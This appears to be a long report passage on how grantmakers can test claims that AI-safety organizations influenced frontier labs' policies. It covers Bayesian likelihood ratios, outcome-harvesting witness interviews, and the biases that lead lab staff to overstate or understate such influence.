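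A lab's admission that a critic influenced it is strong evidence only if the lab would have preferred not to make it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lab executive concedes at a hostile public hearing that a critic's campaign changed the lab's safety framework. Executives dislike making such admissions and may well keep quiet even when the critic is right, but they have even less reason to invent the influence. If they would admit real influence 20% of the time and admit influence 1% of the time when there was none, the likelihood ratio is 20, and even odds rise to a 95% probability. A more cautious funder might put the chance of a false admission at 5%, which gives a ratio of 4 and raises even odds to 80%. A friendly official might confirm real influence 90% of the time but also politely say yes 60% of the time when there was none, for a ratio of only 1.5. The president of the African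 Development Bank, who praised the Center for Global Development's report and later joined its board, was closer to the friendly official.

Whether the likelihood ratio is 20 or 4 matters more when the prior is lower. A funder who started at 20% would end at 83% with a ratio of 20 and at 50% with a ratio of 4, and might renew a grant only in the first case.

### The gorilla permits in Uganda

In October 2014 the board of the Uganda Wildlife Authority decided to raise local communities' share of each permit to watch mountain gorillas from $5 to $10. The Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group, a network led by IIED, regarded the decision as one of its successes. IIED was checking its own influence when an internal team examined this claim, with Befani advising on method. IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda* summarizes the evaluation.

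The network had a plausible claim to influence. Its research had linked illegal activity in Bwindi Impenetrable National Park to local discontent over how the authority shared revenue. Its chairman asked the authority in writing for an increase from $5 to $10, and a member of both organizations championed the change. But the communities had also been pressing for more money, especially because the authority had just raised the price of a permit.

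According to IIED, the network appeared to have shaped the decision and sped it up. Funders should test these two effects separately with labs, since bringing a policy forward by six months is a different achievement from changing its content. The evidence Befani later weighed for this case consists of documents, including a letter, minutes and emails. Such records are often stronger evidence than interviews, because people write them at the time for their own purposes, while an interviewee usually knows what the evaluator hopes to hear. Befani told IIED that confidence in some parts of the claim stayed modest because the team could not talk to people who might have given stronger evidence.

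The case also shows that one document can serve as a different kind of test for each part of a claim. Befani rates the network's research report as doubly decisive for the statement that the network did the research, a hoop test for the statement that it used the findings to request the increase, and a straw in the wind for the statement that it contributed to the decision. Similarly, a grantee's published proposal to a lab proves that the grantee had the idea but provides little evidence about why the lab acted.

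In 2021 Befani put numbers on four pieces of evidence for the statement that the network had contributed to the decision.

| Evidence | Probability if the network contributed | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails or minutes that acknowledge the research | 77% | 28% | 2.75 |
| The letter requesting the increase | 50% | 15% | 3.3 |
| No sign of other research with similar conclusions | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
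| Board minutes in which a network member proposes the increase | 60% | 5% | 12 |

If the four are independent, the ratios multiply to 165 and raise a prior of 0.5 to 0.994.

That figure looks too high. Befani makes only "a cautious case" for treating the evidence as independent, and given the letter, it is hardly surprising that a network member repeated the request at a board meeting. The 5% is also debatable, because a person with a seat in both organizations might know what the board was ready to accept and propose exactly that. With Befani's estimate, the minutes alone would raise a 50% probability to 92%. If the 5% were 30%, the minutes would raise it to only 67%.

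Befani offers a correction for evidence that overlaps. The evaluator moves the two probabilities for the second piece towards each other until the gap between them has halved, and repeats this if the overlap is large. In Befani's example, the letter and the minutes bear on a narrower statement, that the network asked for the increase. The letter alone gives a probability of 0.980, and both together give 0.9997 if they are independent. One correction lowers this to 0.993 and a second to 0.988. The size of the correction is a rule of thumb, but applying it guards against the common error of counting overlapping evidence as independent, as when five lab employees who all heard the same story from one colleague are treated as five witnesses.

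*Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016), a briefing on the Uganda work, suggests that evaluators stop trying to measure a programme's net effect and instead establish whether a clearly defined process of change took place. That is a reasonable response to the lack of control groups. But a network can play a real part in a process that would have ended the same way without it, so a funder still has to ask separately whether the network changed the outcome. In Uganda, the best evidence against the network's influence would have been a document showing that the board was already considering a similar change before the lobbying began.

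### Weakest step or product

Most influence claims have several steps, so evaluators need a rule for combining the steps into one rating. The Uganda team gave each mechanism the rating of its weakest step. Befani also caps the rating at that of the weakest step in a later evaluation of the British electricity market.

In a study of deforestation in Brazil, Befani multiplied the confidence levels that each of three policies had worked as intended (0.966, 0.919 and 0.966), which gave a probability of 0.86 that all three had worked. The weakest-step rule, which takes the lowest of the three levels, would have given 0.92.

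The two rules differ much more when several steps are doubtful. In the earlier invented example of four steps with a 70% chance each, the weakest-step rule gives 70% and multiplication gives 24%. Multiplication is right in that example because each 70% was the chance that a step held if the one before it held. The 70% is only an upper limit, since a chain can't be more probable than its weakest step. If a funder estimates each step on its own, multiplication is exact only when the steps are independent. If the steps tend to hold or fail together, the true probability is between the product and the probability of the weakest step.

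When only one step is doubtful, the choice between the two rules makes little difference. In Amman, the copied text made two of the three steps practically certain, but the evidence that researchers had used the interview protocols supported only 0.79, so both rules give about 0.79 for the whole chain. The weakest step is also the most useful one to investigate next. A reliable account of the Amman fieldwork could have added a lot, even though more copied text would have added almost nothing.

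Grantees sometimes also claim several routes to a lab, such as a workshop, comments on a draft and private advice. If any one of them would have been enough, each additional route raises the probability of influence, whereas an additional required step lowers it. In the Brazilian study, the chance that at least one of the three policies had worked was 0.9999. A funder should check whether a claim requires every step to have happened or only one route to have worked.

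### Where the probabilities come from

The main objection to this approach is that the probabilities are subjective. Nobody has a record of how often labs credit a critic who had no effect on them, or how often a network proposes a policy that a board had already chosen, so a figure like 0.994 can look more precise than the estimates behind it. Befani (2020), in *Practical solutions to common problems*, concedes that evaluators are often unsure how to estimate the probabilities and that some are uncomfortable using numbers at all.

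One reply is to use ranges. On Befani's verbal scale, "high confidence" means 85% to 95% and "reasonable certainty" means 95% to 99%. Suppose an evaluator has high confidence of finding the evidence if the claim is true and reasonable certainty of not finding it if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is then between 17 and 95, which raises a prior of 50% to between 94% and 99%. That range is narrow partly because the prior was 50%. With a prior of 10%, the same evidence gives between 65% and 91%.

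Evaluators can also ask several people for estimates. Befani describes procedures in which experts give their estimates without conferring, discuss them freely or exchange views in a controlled way. Befani favours open discussion but had not fully tested this in evaluations. Bennett mentions asking a crowd of experts or laypeople. Several judges can correct one person's odd guess, but they help less if they all work in AI safety, know the grantee and want it to have succeeded.

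The best reply is that explicit numbers are easier to challenge. If a grantee thinks a funder has been unfair, the two can find out whether they disagree about the prior, what a document means, or how likely the document would be if the claim were false. Befani also explains why two kinds of low estimate are suspect when the evaluator wants the claim to be true. A low probability of finding the evidence if the claim is false makes the evidence look stronger when it turns up, and a low probability of finding it even if the claim is true makes its absence look harmless.

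Methodologists still disagree about whether the formal version is worth the effort. *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021) responds to criticism of how researchers apply it and of its drawbacks relative to its benefits, and takes a much more positive view than the critics. Bennett is more cautious and concludes that explicit Bayesian process tracing "holds promise, but not yet proof" of improving evaluations. Proof would be especially hard to get for influence claims, because a funder seldom finds out for certain why a lab changed its policy. The funder therefore can rarely check, as a forecaster can, whether claims given a 90% chance turn out to be true nine times out of ten.

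Bennett recommends formal analysis only for the few pieces of evidence that best distinguish between the explanations, because the calculations quickly become tedious. For most grants, this probably means estimating likelihood ratios for two or three items, such as a dated draft or an admission the lab had reason to avoid, and describing the rest in words.

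## Asking lab staff whether an organization changed anything

The most direct way to learn why a lab changed a policy is to ask the people who changed it. Evaluators of advocacy, development programmes and university research have procedures a funder could borrow for this. In the invented case of the two-week minimum for outside testing, the funder wants to know what happened between the grantee's email in March and the lab's new framework in June.

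An evaluator should read the public documents before calling anyone. *Outcome Harvesting Substantiation Decision-Making Tool* (Wilson-Grau, Serpe and colleagues, 2025) recommends this too, but warns that documents confirming a change often contain too little about who contributed to it, so the evaluator also has to talk to people outside the organization making the claim.

### Choosing whom to ask

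In outcome harvesting, evaluators start from a change that has already happened and work backwards to see whether and how an organization contributed to it. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012) describes the steps. The evaluator drafts a description of the change and the organization's part in it, revises the draft with the organization, and then checks it with someone who knows about the change but is independent of the organization, a step called substantiation. The Transparency and Accountability Initiative (2021), a group of donors, used outcome harvesting to evaluate its own efforts to make public who really owns companies.

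Wilson-Grau and Britt allow the organization to recommend the witness, although a donor or an ally may choose one instead. Evaluators in Cambodia asked each partner organization for two or three names, drew one at random and telephoned that person. Evaluators of a five-year programme funded by the Dutch foreign ministry chose the witnesses themselves. The programme had recorded 1,700 outcomes, so they took a sample and paid special attention to cases where it claimed a big contribution to something important.

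Drawing names at random, as in Cambodia, doesn't remove the bias if the grantee chooses which names go into the draw. Suppose ten lab employees dealt with the grantee's proposal and three of them think it mattered. If the grantee lists only those three, all three will confirm that it mattered. If the funder picks three of the ten at random, the chance that all three will confirm it is 1 in 120.

The funder usually needs the grantee's help to find witnesses, since the grantee knows who answered its emails. The funder can ask for the names of everyone at the lab who dealt with the proposal, including anyone who disliked it, and choose whom to interview. It can look for people the grantee left out by checking who signed the lab's publications and by asking each witness who might tell the story differently.

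Testimony from people with a stake in the result is a familiar problem in British universities. Universities submit case studies of their research's effects outside academia to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's assessment of university research, and support them with testimonials. *Writing Impact Case Studies* (Reichard, Reed and colleagues, 2020) compared high-scoring and low-scoring case studies from 2014. Some of the low-scoring ones relied on testimonials from the people who had commissioned the research, and in one a publisher commented on the success of its own book. The comparison shows what assessors find credible, not necessarily what is true. A lab employee who invited the grantee to advise the lab is in a similar position to someone who commissioned research. That employee may know more than anyone else about what the advice did, so the funder should talk to them,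 but also to other people.

People in different jobs also see different parts of a decision. Labs divide the work in their own ways, but a funder could start from something like this:

| Witness | Could have seen | Probably did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the policy | Drafts, comments and the order in which wording appeared | Some of the executives' reasons for approving it |
| Safety researcher | Whether the lab's tests changed, and whether colleagues used the grantee's methods | Negotiations over the final text |
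| Executive | Why the lab approved the change, and how much laws and competitors mattered | Where the policy team found a particular sentence |
| Former employee | The discussion up to the day they left | Later drafts, and old files they can no longer open |
| Employee of a rival lab | Whether the grantee made the same proposal there, and what came of it | Anything internal to the lab in question |

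The policy's author is the best witness for the two-week minimum, because the claim depends on when that number first appeared in a draft. A safety researcher would be a better witness if the claim were that the grantee had changed how the lab runs its tests. Rival labs can help show whether the change would have happened without the grantee. If a lab that never heard from the grantee introduced the same minimum that summer, a law or an industry trend becomes a more likely cause.

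Wilson-Grau and colleagues suggest contacting two or three witnesses for each claim and expecting one or two to reply. Some claims will have no willing witness. The guide tells evaluators to treat these claims as unsubstantiated and list them among the study's limitations, and a funder should do the same.

### Making contact

An interviewee who knows that a funder is about to judge a particular grantee will probably think about that grantee throughout the conversation. *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, by Coffman and Reed, describes bellwether interviews, which avoid this by hiding the subject. The evaluator decides which kinds of influential people to interview, such as politicians, journalists and business leaders, and asks experts to nominate individuals who follow a broad range of policy issues. At least half of the interviewees should have no special connection to the issue under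 study. The invitation describes the conversation only in general terms. The interviewer may then begin by asking which three issues are at the top of the policy agenda, so anyone who mentions the issue under study does so unprompted.

The Harvard Family Research Project developed the method to evaluate the Packard Foundation's ten-year grant programme for universal preschool in California. The evaluators interviewed 40 people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, none of whom Packard funded. Coffman and Reed say that the method has been used in real evaluations, but they give no figures on its accuracy. It also measures how prominent an issue is, rather than who influenced a decision. If more Californian leaders brought up preschool in 2008 than in 2005, news coverage or another campaign could have caused the increase.

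A funder can still use the general invitation. It might write, "We are trying to understand how labs revise their testing policies, and would like to ask about your June revision." This is true and doesn't name the grantee. The witness can easily guess the grantee if everyone in the field knows that the funder supports only one group working on outside testing, so it helps to ask about several parts of the framework. Before the conversation ends, the funder should also say which claim it is checking and let the witness withdraw anything they have said.

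It is better to call early. The University of Sussex, in *10 tips for getting a good testimonial to corroborate your impact*, advises its researchers to ask while the witness still remembers the work and has not left the organization, though not too soon. Coffman and Reed describe a similar lesson from 2006, when the evaluation group Innovation Network was following a coalition for US immigration reform. Its evaluators could not interview the coalition's leaders at the height of the Senate action, so they lacked information on the leaders' dealings with policymakers. They began holding debriefs shortly after such periods instead. For a lab, that means calling in the weeks after it publishes a new framework. If the funder waits until the grant comes up for renewal, the framework's author may have forgotten the order of events or moved to another company.

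### Asking the questions

The interviewer should ask why the policy changed before mentioning the grantee. For the invented case, the questions could run as follows:

1. What led the lab to add a minimum testing time to its framework?
2. When did the idea first come up, and who raised it?
3. What did the draft say before then? Is there a dated version or message you could check?
4. What other options did you consider, and why did you reject them?
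5. Did anyone outside the lab affect the decision?
6. The grantee sent your team a proposal in March. Did you see it, and what happened to it?
7. If that email had never arrived, what would the framework have said in June? What makes you think so?
8. Who at the lab might remember this differently?

The question "How important was the grantee's proposal to your new testing policy?" assumes that the proposal had some importance and leaves the witness to decide only how much. A yes to the less leading question "Did the grantee influence your policy?" still gives the funder no date or document to check.

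If the witness names the grantee in answer to one of the first five questions, that deserves a higher likelihood ratio than agreement after the interviewer has brought up the name. If the witness doesn't name the grantee, that is harder to interpret, because the policy's author may have taken the two-week figure from a colleague without knowing that the colleague had read it in the grantee's email. The sixth question gives the witness a chance to remember, and the third might lead to a message that shows where the colleague got the figure.

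The seventh question is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that did not happen, so the interviewer should press for the facts behind the answer. "We would have done it anyway" is much stronger evidence from someone who can point to a February plan that included a testing minimum than from someone who only feels that the lab was moving in that direction. The evaluators of the Dutch programme assessed whether its contribution had been necessary for an outcome and whether it had been sufficient. Here, the grantee's email may have been necessary, in that nobody else would have proposed a minimum, but insufficient, because the lab acted only once a legal deadline approached.

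Outcome harvesting offers a shorter alternative, a form with two questions. Wilson-Grau and Britt give the example of the Association for Women's Rights in Development (AWID), which said it had contributed to the release of a women's rights defender from prison in Iran. The witness reads AWID's account and marks "fully agree", "partially agree" or "disagree", once for the description of the release and once for the description of AWID's influence on it. Separating the two makes sense because someone can be certain that a prisoner was released without knowing why. But few people outside the Iranian government could have known its reasons, and a witness who had watched AWID's campaign closely might still have answered "fully agree" to the second question. A lab employee could do the same after attending every meeting with the grantee but none of the meetings where the lab made its decision.

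The form is also leading, because the witness sees the organization's version before giving their own. A funder could use it at the end of the interview, after the open questions. Neither of the two outcome harvesting guides reports how often witnesses' judgments are correct.

### Recording the answers

A useful record separates what the witness saw from what they concluded. For example, "The two-week figure was in the draft I received on 4 April" is an observation that someone can check, while "Their work was very influential" is an opinion. According to the REF's *Guide for testimonies*, a testimonial should be a factual statement that corroborates a specific claim. The REF's rules, as quoted by the University of Sussex, accept opinions in some cases, such as when the research was meant to change public understanding. They also require universities to make clear whether a witness helped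 bring about the impact or is only reporting on it.

The funder also needs to record how the witness knows each thing they report. Coffman and Reed describe a scale that advocates use to rate their confidence in what they know about a politician's views. Third-hand or unverifiable information rates lowest, consistent but not fully verifiable information from more than one source rates in the middle, and information from direct contact or a trusted source rates highest. Their example of weak evidence is a politician who claims to "love the issue" in a small meeting, under pressure to say something positive. A lab employee's praise for a grantee on a call with the grantee's funder is weak evidence for the same reason.

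The notes should record the conversation in order, so that a later reader can see whether the witness or the interviewer first named the grantee. The witness should get a chance to correct the notes. If a correction softens a statement, the funder should keep both versions, because the witness may have remembered something or may have regretted being frank.

### Returning to the grantee

Suppose the policy's author says that a draft from February, a month before the grantee's email, already contained a two-week minimum. The funder should take this to the grantee before reaching a verdict. The grantee may have no answer, or it may produce notes of a January conversation in which it suggested two weeks to one of the lab's researchers. In the second case, the original claim would still be false, because the email did not cause the change, but the funder could call that researcher to check the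 new claim.

Wilson-Grau and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what to do when witnesses contradict each other or when the organization stands by an account that a witness has rejected. They say evaluators may let the organization revise its claim in response to witnesses if the purpose is to learn how change happens, but not if they have to pass judgment. A funder deciding on a renewal is passing judgment, so it should leave the original claim on record and put the grantee's reply next to it. Otherwise, a grantee could exaggerate at no risk and correct the claim only when someone checks.

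A witness's disagreement does not always mean that the claim is wrong. Wilson-Grau and Britt note that a witness may reject a description because it is incomplete, for example because it leaves out another organization that worked on the same change. If two witnesses still disagree after follow-up questions, the funder should report both accounts, because a compromise would describe events in a way that neither witness believes.

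### What anonymity gains and costs

Lab employees may speak more openly if the funder promises that neither their employer nor the grantee will learn what they said. The funder has to keep that promise when it goes back to the grantee. If only one person could have known about the February draft, mentioning it would identify that person, so the funder needs their permission first.

A witness who speaks anonymously is still bound by any confidentiality agreement they signed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that its agreements contain confidentiality clauses that could restrict some public disclosures, with exceptions for reports inside the company or to regulators. Those exceptions don't cover talking to a grantmaker. The institute also criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Interviewers should therefore tell witnesses that they may decline any question,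 and should not ask them for internal documents. A witness can often check a date in a document without sharing the document.

People who rely on anonymous testimony cannot tell whether a "lab employee" wrote the policy or only heard about it, or whether that person used to work for the grantee. The REF has a partial solution. According to *Everything you need to know about the final REF2021 guidance on impact*, a summary by the consultancy Fast Track Impact, universities referred to witnesses by role and organization and entered their names in a separate part of the submission system. They could also supply contact details for up to five witnesses per case study, so that someone could call them to check. This protects witnesses' anonymity less well at a lab, where "an author of the safety framework" may describe only three people.

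A trusted intermediary could collect the testimony instead, such as an academic or professional evaluator who takes no money from the grantee or the lab and whose fee does not depend on the result. The intermediary would agree on the questions with the funder, confirm each witness's job and ties to the grantee, and keep the names confidential. The funder would receive a summary of what each witness had seen directly, how many people had declined to talk, and whether several accounts traced back to the same source. A second person bound by the same promise of confidentiality could check the summary against the intermediary's notes.

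An intermediary would work best if several funders shared it. If it asked about a dozen organizations at four labs, it could report on all of them together, which would make individual witnesses harder to identify. As in bellwether interviews, witnesses also could not guess who was being evaluated. But the funders could no longer ask their own follow-up questions, and a grantee would have to answer criticism from someone it cannot identify. The cost would be hard to justify for a small grant but worthwhile when an organization asks for millions of dollars based on its influence on labs.

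### What labs say in public

Labs sometimes credit outside organizations unprompted, as Anthropic did when it thanked ARC Evals in its 2023 policy. A name in a list of thanks shows that the lab had contact with the organization and wanted to be courteous. A citation next to the two-week figure would be much stronger evidence of influence, although a lab can also add one to support a decision it has already made.

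A missing credit proves little about an organization's influence, because labs can decide how much of an outsider's contribution the public sees. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what its system cards include about outside testing, and that some testers, including government ones, prefer to keep their full findings private. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of testers' findings.

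These answers come from the company survey in the institute's AI Safety Index of summer 2026. The institute emailed its questions in April, and five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and China's Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was xAI's first refusal since the index began. Most questions were multiple choice, companies could skip any question, and the institute published the replies in full. Employees could share the link and fill in the survey together, so an answer represents the company rather than an identifiable witness. The institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it.

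The survey covers whistleblowing, outside testing, the internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. It has no questions about why a company changed a policy or whose advice it took. The answers therefore cannot confirm an influence claim, but they can help check parts of one. For example, OpenAI wrote that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR had limited capacity and a broader pilot project with OpenAI was already under way. If a grantee in METR's position claimed that its tests of GPT-5.5 had changed how OpenAI released the model, the funder could reject the claim based on this answer alone.

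Some answers also help a funder decide which lab staff to interview. OpenAI listed METR among the testers with which it has no financial ties, but left Apollo Research and SecureBio off that list. Google DeepMind said it pays outside testers regardless of what they conclude, and named Apollo Research as one of them. An employee who manages a contract with a grantee has a reason to describe the work as useful, so the funder should also interview someone who doesn't manage the contract.

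On the invented claim, two of the companies reported that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release was more than two weeks. That answer covers only one tester and one model, and it doesn't show whether the lab has a minimum, when it began to allow that much time or who persuaded it to. The institute could make the next edition more useful to funders by asking which changes to a company's safety framework since the last survey followed an outside recommendation, and who made it. Companies could skip the question, but funders could compare any names on record with the grantee's claim and the lab's drafts.

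## Why lab staff may overstate or understate an organization's influence

Lab employees can answer every question honestly and still mislead a funder, because friendships, money and memory affect how they judge an organization. Anthropic's staff have reasons both to overstate and to understate an organization's influence. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, so some probably have friends at the nonprofits a funder would ask about and may give them too much credit. But in the run-up to Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, several prominent safety advocates publicly broke with the company. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. Employees may be reluctant to admit that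 such critics influenced the company.

Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and many of them probably have no connection to either group. A funder therefore needs to know the individual witness's history as well as the lab's reputation.

### Reasons to overstate influence

Courtesy is probably the most common reason for overstating influence. In the invented case of the two-week testing minimum, a member of the lab's policy team loses nothing by calling the grantee's email useful, but saying it wasn't might leave an acquaintance without a salary. Employers have the same problem with references. In a 1998 review of 85 years of research on hiring, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between reference checks and later job performance at 0.26, where 1 is perfect prediction. References therefore help somewhat, but they account for only about 7% of the variation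 in performance. The comparison is loose, because a referee helps to predict someone's work while a lab witness describes a past decision. But both usually like the person they are discussing, and neither bears the consequences of a bad choice.

People also move between labs and the nonprofits that study them. METR, for example, welcomed an economist who had most recently worked at OpenAI (*Progress Report September-November 2025*, 2025). A lab employee who used to work for a grantee may want its record to look good, and one who hopes to work there won't want to be the reason it loses a grant. Employees who are thinking of starting a nonprofit may also be biased, since they may soon apply to the funder for money.

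Some lab employees donate to the organizations they might have to judge. METR used to accept donations from individual lab employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now says it cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. But employees who gave under the old rule may still want to believe that their gifts did some good, so funders should ask about past donations as well.

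Other grantees may have no such rule, and lab employees will soon have far more to give. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, although many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The company matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares. A safety organization that received such a gift could have a donor inside the lab and, until someone sold the shares, a financial interest in the lab's success.

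The lab itself gains from appearing to listen to safety organizations, and people can easily read too much into its contact with a nonprofit. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its early work on those models was informal and done under a confidentiality agreement, with no formal expectation that it would affect the decision to release them. A lab can name an outside tester and seem more closely supervised than it is without saying anything false. An employee who cares about the lab's reputation might likewise describe a friendly exchange as influence.

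### Reasons to understate influence

People tend to remember their own contributions best. In a 1979 study, the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much of the responsibility for 20 household activities was theirs. For most activities, the spouses' shares added up to more than 100%. This was true even of causing arguments, so vanity can't be the full explanation. A lab employee who wrote a framework will remember weeks of drafting and may have spent two minutes on the grantee's email.

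Vanity and ambition can also lead staff to understate outside influence. A policy author who wants a promotion has little reason to credit outsiders with the best idea in the document. The employer may want the credit too. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety", and a company that presents itself as a leader will prefer to describe a good policy as its own initiative. But the same lab may stress its openness to advice when it talks to a regulator.

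Contracts have also discouraged frank testimony. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard departure papers, said it would not take away anyone's vested equity, and released former employees from the obligation unless the agreement bound both sides. A funder reading older testimony should check whether the witness was under such an agreement when they gave it.

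These agreements probably distorted accounts of some organizations more than others. A former employee could say "METR gave us useful advice" without disparaging anyone, but saying "we added the test only because our critics embarrassed us" might count as disparagement. A cautious former employee could therefore credit an adviser and leave out a campaigner's influence.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred labs from retaliating against employees who work on catastrophic risk and report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover a conversation with a grantmaker about who first suggested a testing rule, and confidentiality agreements still apply to it.

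Confidentiality can also prevent the grantee from correcting a lab employee. METR tells its staff to base comments about labs only on public information. If a lab employee denied that METR had any influence, METR might have an email showing otherwise but be unable to share it.

A lab's lawyers have their own reasons to discourage staff from speaking candidly. An employee who says that the lab fixed a weak test after a nonprofit complained also admits that the test was weak. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists legal and reputational harm among the worries developers may have about letting outside evaluators work inside the company. An employee talking to a funder could have the same worries.

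Owning shares strengthens these motives. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and then fell towards $1 trillion, so its employees have recently seen how fast their wealth can change. A listed company also has reason to control what staff tell outsiders about unannounced decisions, because such information can move the share price. One Anthropic employee with equity has argued publicly that the equity does not affect their decisions much. That may be true, but people are poor judges of their own biases, and a funder cannot check the claim.

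Lab staff may not want to credit an organization whose leaders have criticized their lab. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Fortune that many researchers consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If Guidelight ever claimed that one of its benchmarks had changed Anthropic's policy, an Anthropic employee who had read that remark might be reluctant to agree.

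### Mistakes without a motive

Lab staff with no stake in the answer still forget things. In 1992 the management researcher Brian Golden published a study of chief executives who described the strategy their organizations had followed two years earlier. Golden found that 58% of these descriptions did not match earlier reports. Many funders reconsider a grant after a year or two, so a lab employee might have to remember about as far back. The employee would also have to recall a detail, such as the source of one number in a draft, rather than a whole strategy.

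Hindsight distorts memory more predictably. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Similarly, a lab employee who has worked under a two-week minimum for a year may feel that the lab was always going to adopt one, and so underrate the influence of the grantee's email. Someone who knows that the email came shortly before the change may instead overrate its influence in hindsight, because the order of events suggests that the email caused the change.

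Employees who accurately report what they saw can also overstate or understate an organization's influence if they saw only part of what happened. Suppose the policy team received the grantee's email in March, and in April the lab's lawyers told an executive that a new law would require a minimum. An employee who saw only the email would overstate the grantee's influence. But if the executive had already asked for a minimum because of the email, an employee who saw only the lawyers' advice would understate it.

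### What studies of perceived influence have found

The closest evidence on how well people judge influence comes from research on lobbying. None of the studies described here tested lab staff.

*Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) compared three measures of organizations' influence on Swiss energy policy, using a survey that drew usable answers from 312 of the 680 organizations invited. Each organization rated its own influence on a six-point scale and listed others it considered influential. The second measure, reputation, was the number of times others named an organization. The third, preference attainment, compared organizations' answers to 44 questions from public consultations on two energy bills with what parliament decided.

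Organizations' ratings of their own influence agreed modestly with their reputations, measured by mentions from others. But reputation showed no common trend with preference attainment, meaning how often Parliament did what an organization wanted, and self-ratings had only a weak and uneven relationship with it. Organizations got what they wanted in 61% of 4,957 comparisons, although more than half of the organizations were never mentioned. A grantee can therefore often get what it wants from a lab even if no one there considers it influential, and perhaps without having had any influence.

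Budgets made the difference between the measures clearer. The survey divided political budgets into seven bands. With each higher band, organizations rated their own influence about 0.23 points higher and were mentioned more often by others, but their odds of getting what they wanted were about 5% lower. Perhaps rich organizations are more visible than effective. Oeri and colleagues suggest that rich organizations may instead have shaped the bills before the consultation began. Perceptions can reflect that earlier influence, but the comparison of texts could not. The study cannot show which measure is closest to actual influence, but it suggests that when a grantee and a lab employee both call the grantee influential, a comparison of the documents may not support their shared perception.

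Taking part in official working groups helped to explain why richer organizations rated their own influence higher, but not why others named them as influential, probably because outsiders see little of what happens in such groups. Similarly, a safety researcher at a lab might know a grantee's public reports well but not know that its director advises the lab's chief executive.

*Structural lobbying power* (2026) draws on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organizations reported more success in getting the policies they wanted, even when they had done little lobbying. The study uses "bias" to mean that decisions favour some groups, not that respondents misjudge them. Because the leaders reported their own success, though, the result could partly reflect greater confidence at larger organizations. In either case, a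 funder should be careful with a large, respected grantee whose views already match the lab's, because employees may see the lab do what the grantee recommends and assume that the recommendation was the cause.

*High-status lobbyists are most likely to overrate their success* (Lyons, McKay and Reifler, 2019) provides more direct evidence of exaggeration, from American lobbyists judging their own results. After the researchers accounted for actual outcomes, lobbyists for public interest groups were 11% less likely to say that they had met "all" or "most" of their goals, according to the University of Exeter (2019). Because the lobbyists were rating themselves, the study is most relevant to grantees' own claims, but it is also a reason for caution when a senior lab employee describes their own part in a decision.

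### How much a witness should change a funder's mind

A funder can allow for these biases in the likelihood ratio it assigns to each witness's testimony. In an invented example, the funder starts out 50% confident that a claim of influence is true. A friendly witness confirms 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. A reluctant witness, such as an employee who dislikes the grantee, confirms 40% of true claims and 5% of false ones.

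| Testimony | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One friendly witness confirms | 1.5 | 60% |
| Three independent friendly witnesses confirm | 3.4 | 77% |
| Three friendly witnesses repeat what one colleague told them | 1.5 | 60% |
| A friendly witness does not confirm | 0.25 | 20% |
| A reluctant witness confirms | 8 | 89% |
| A reluctant witness does not confirm | 0.63 | 39% |

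One reluctant witness is stronger evidence than three friendly ones, even if the friendly ones are independent. Three friends of the grantee may well not be independent, even if they have never discussed the matter, because a shared wish to be kind would make all of them more likely to confirm the same false claim. The 77% is therefore closer to an upper limit.

When a lab employee who likes a grantee can't confirm its influence, that is stronger evidence than the employee's support would be. If the employee also handled the grantee's proposal and cannot think of any effect, the probability that the grantee influenced the lab falls from 50% to 20%. Funders miss this evidence when they use friendly witnesses only to collect praise.

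When a friendly witness and a reluctant one disagree, the effect on the probability depends on which of them confirms the claim. If only the friendly witness confirms it, the ratios multiply to about 0.95 and the probability is 49%, almost where it began. If only the reluctant witness confirms it, the ratios multiply to 2 and the probability rises to 67%.

The funder must also distinguish a denial from a refusal to answer. The 39% figure holds only if the reluctant witness was free to speak. If the lab's lawyers have told everyone to decline such calls, silence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and the probability should stay at 50%.

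### What happens when funders reward praise

Funders who treat lab approval as a sign of success give grantees a reason to seek it. In its late 2025 progress report, METR quotes Anthropic's comments on METR's review of one of the company's risk reports. METR also uses the progress report to ask donors for money, and says that each of its three main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026. Any nonprofit would show its donors praise from an organization it is trying to influence, but a grantee that needs more of that praise may hesitate to publish something the lab won't like.

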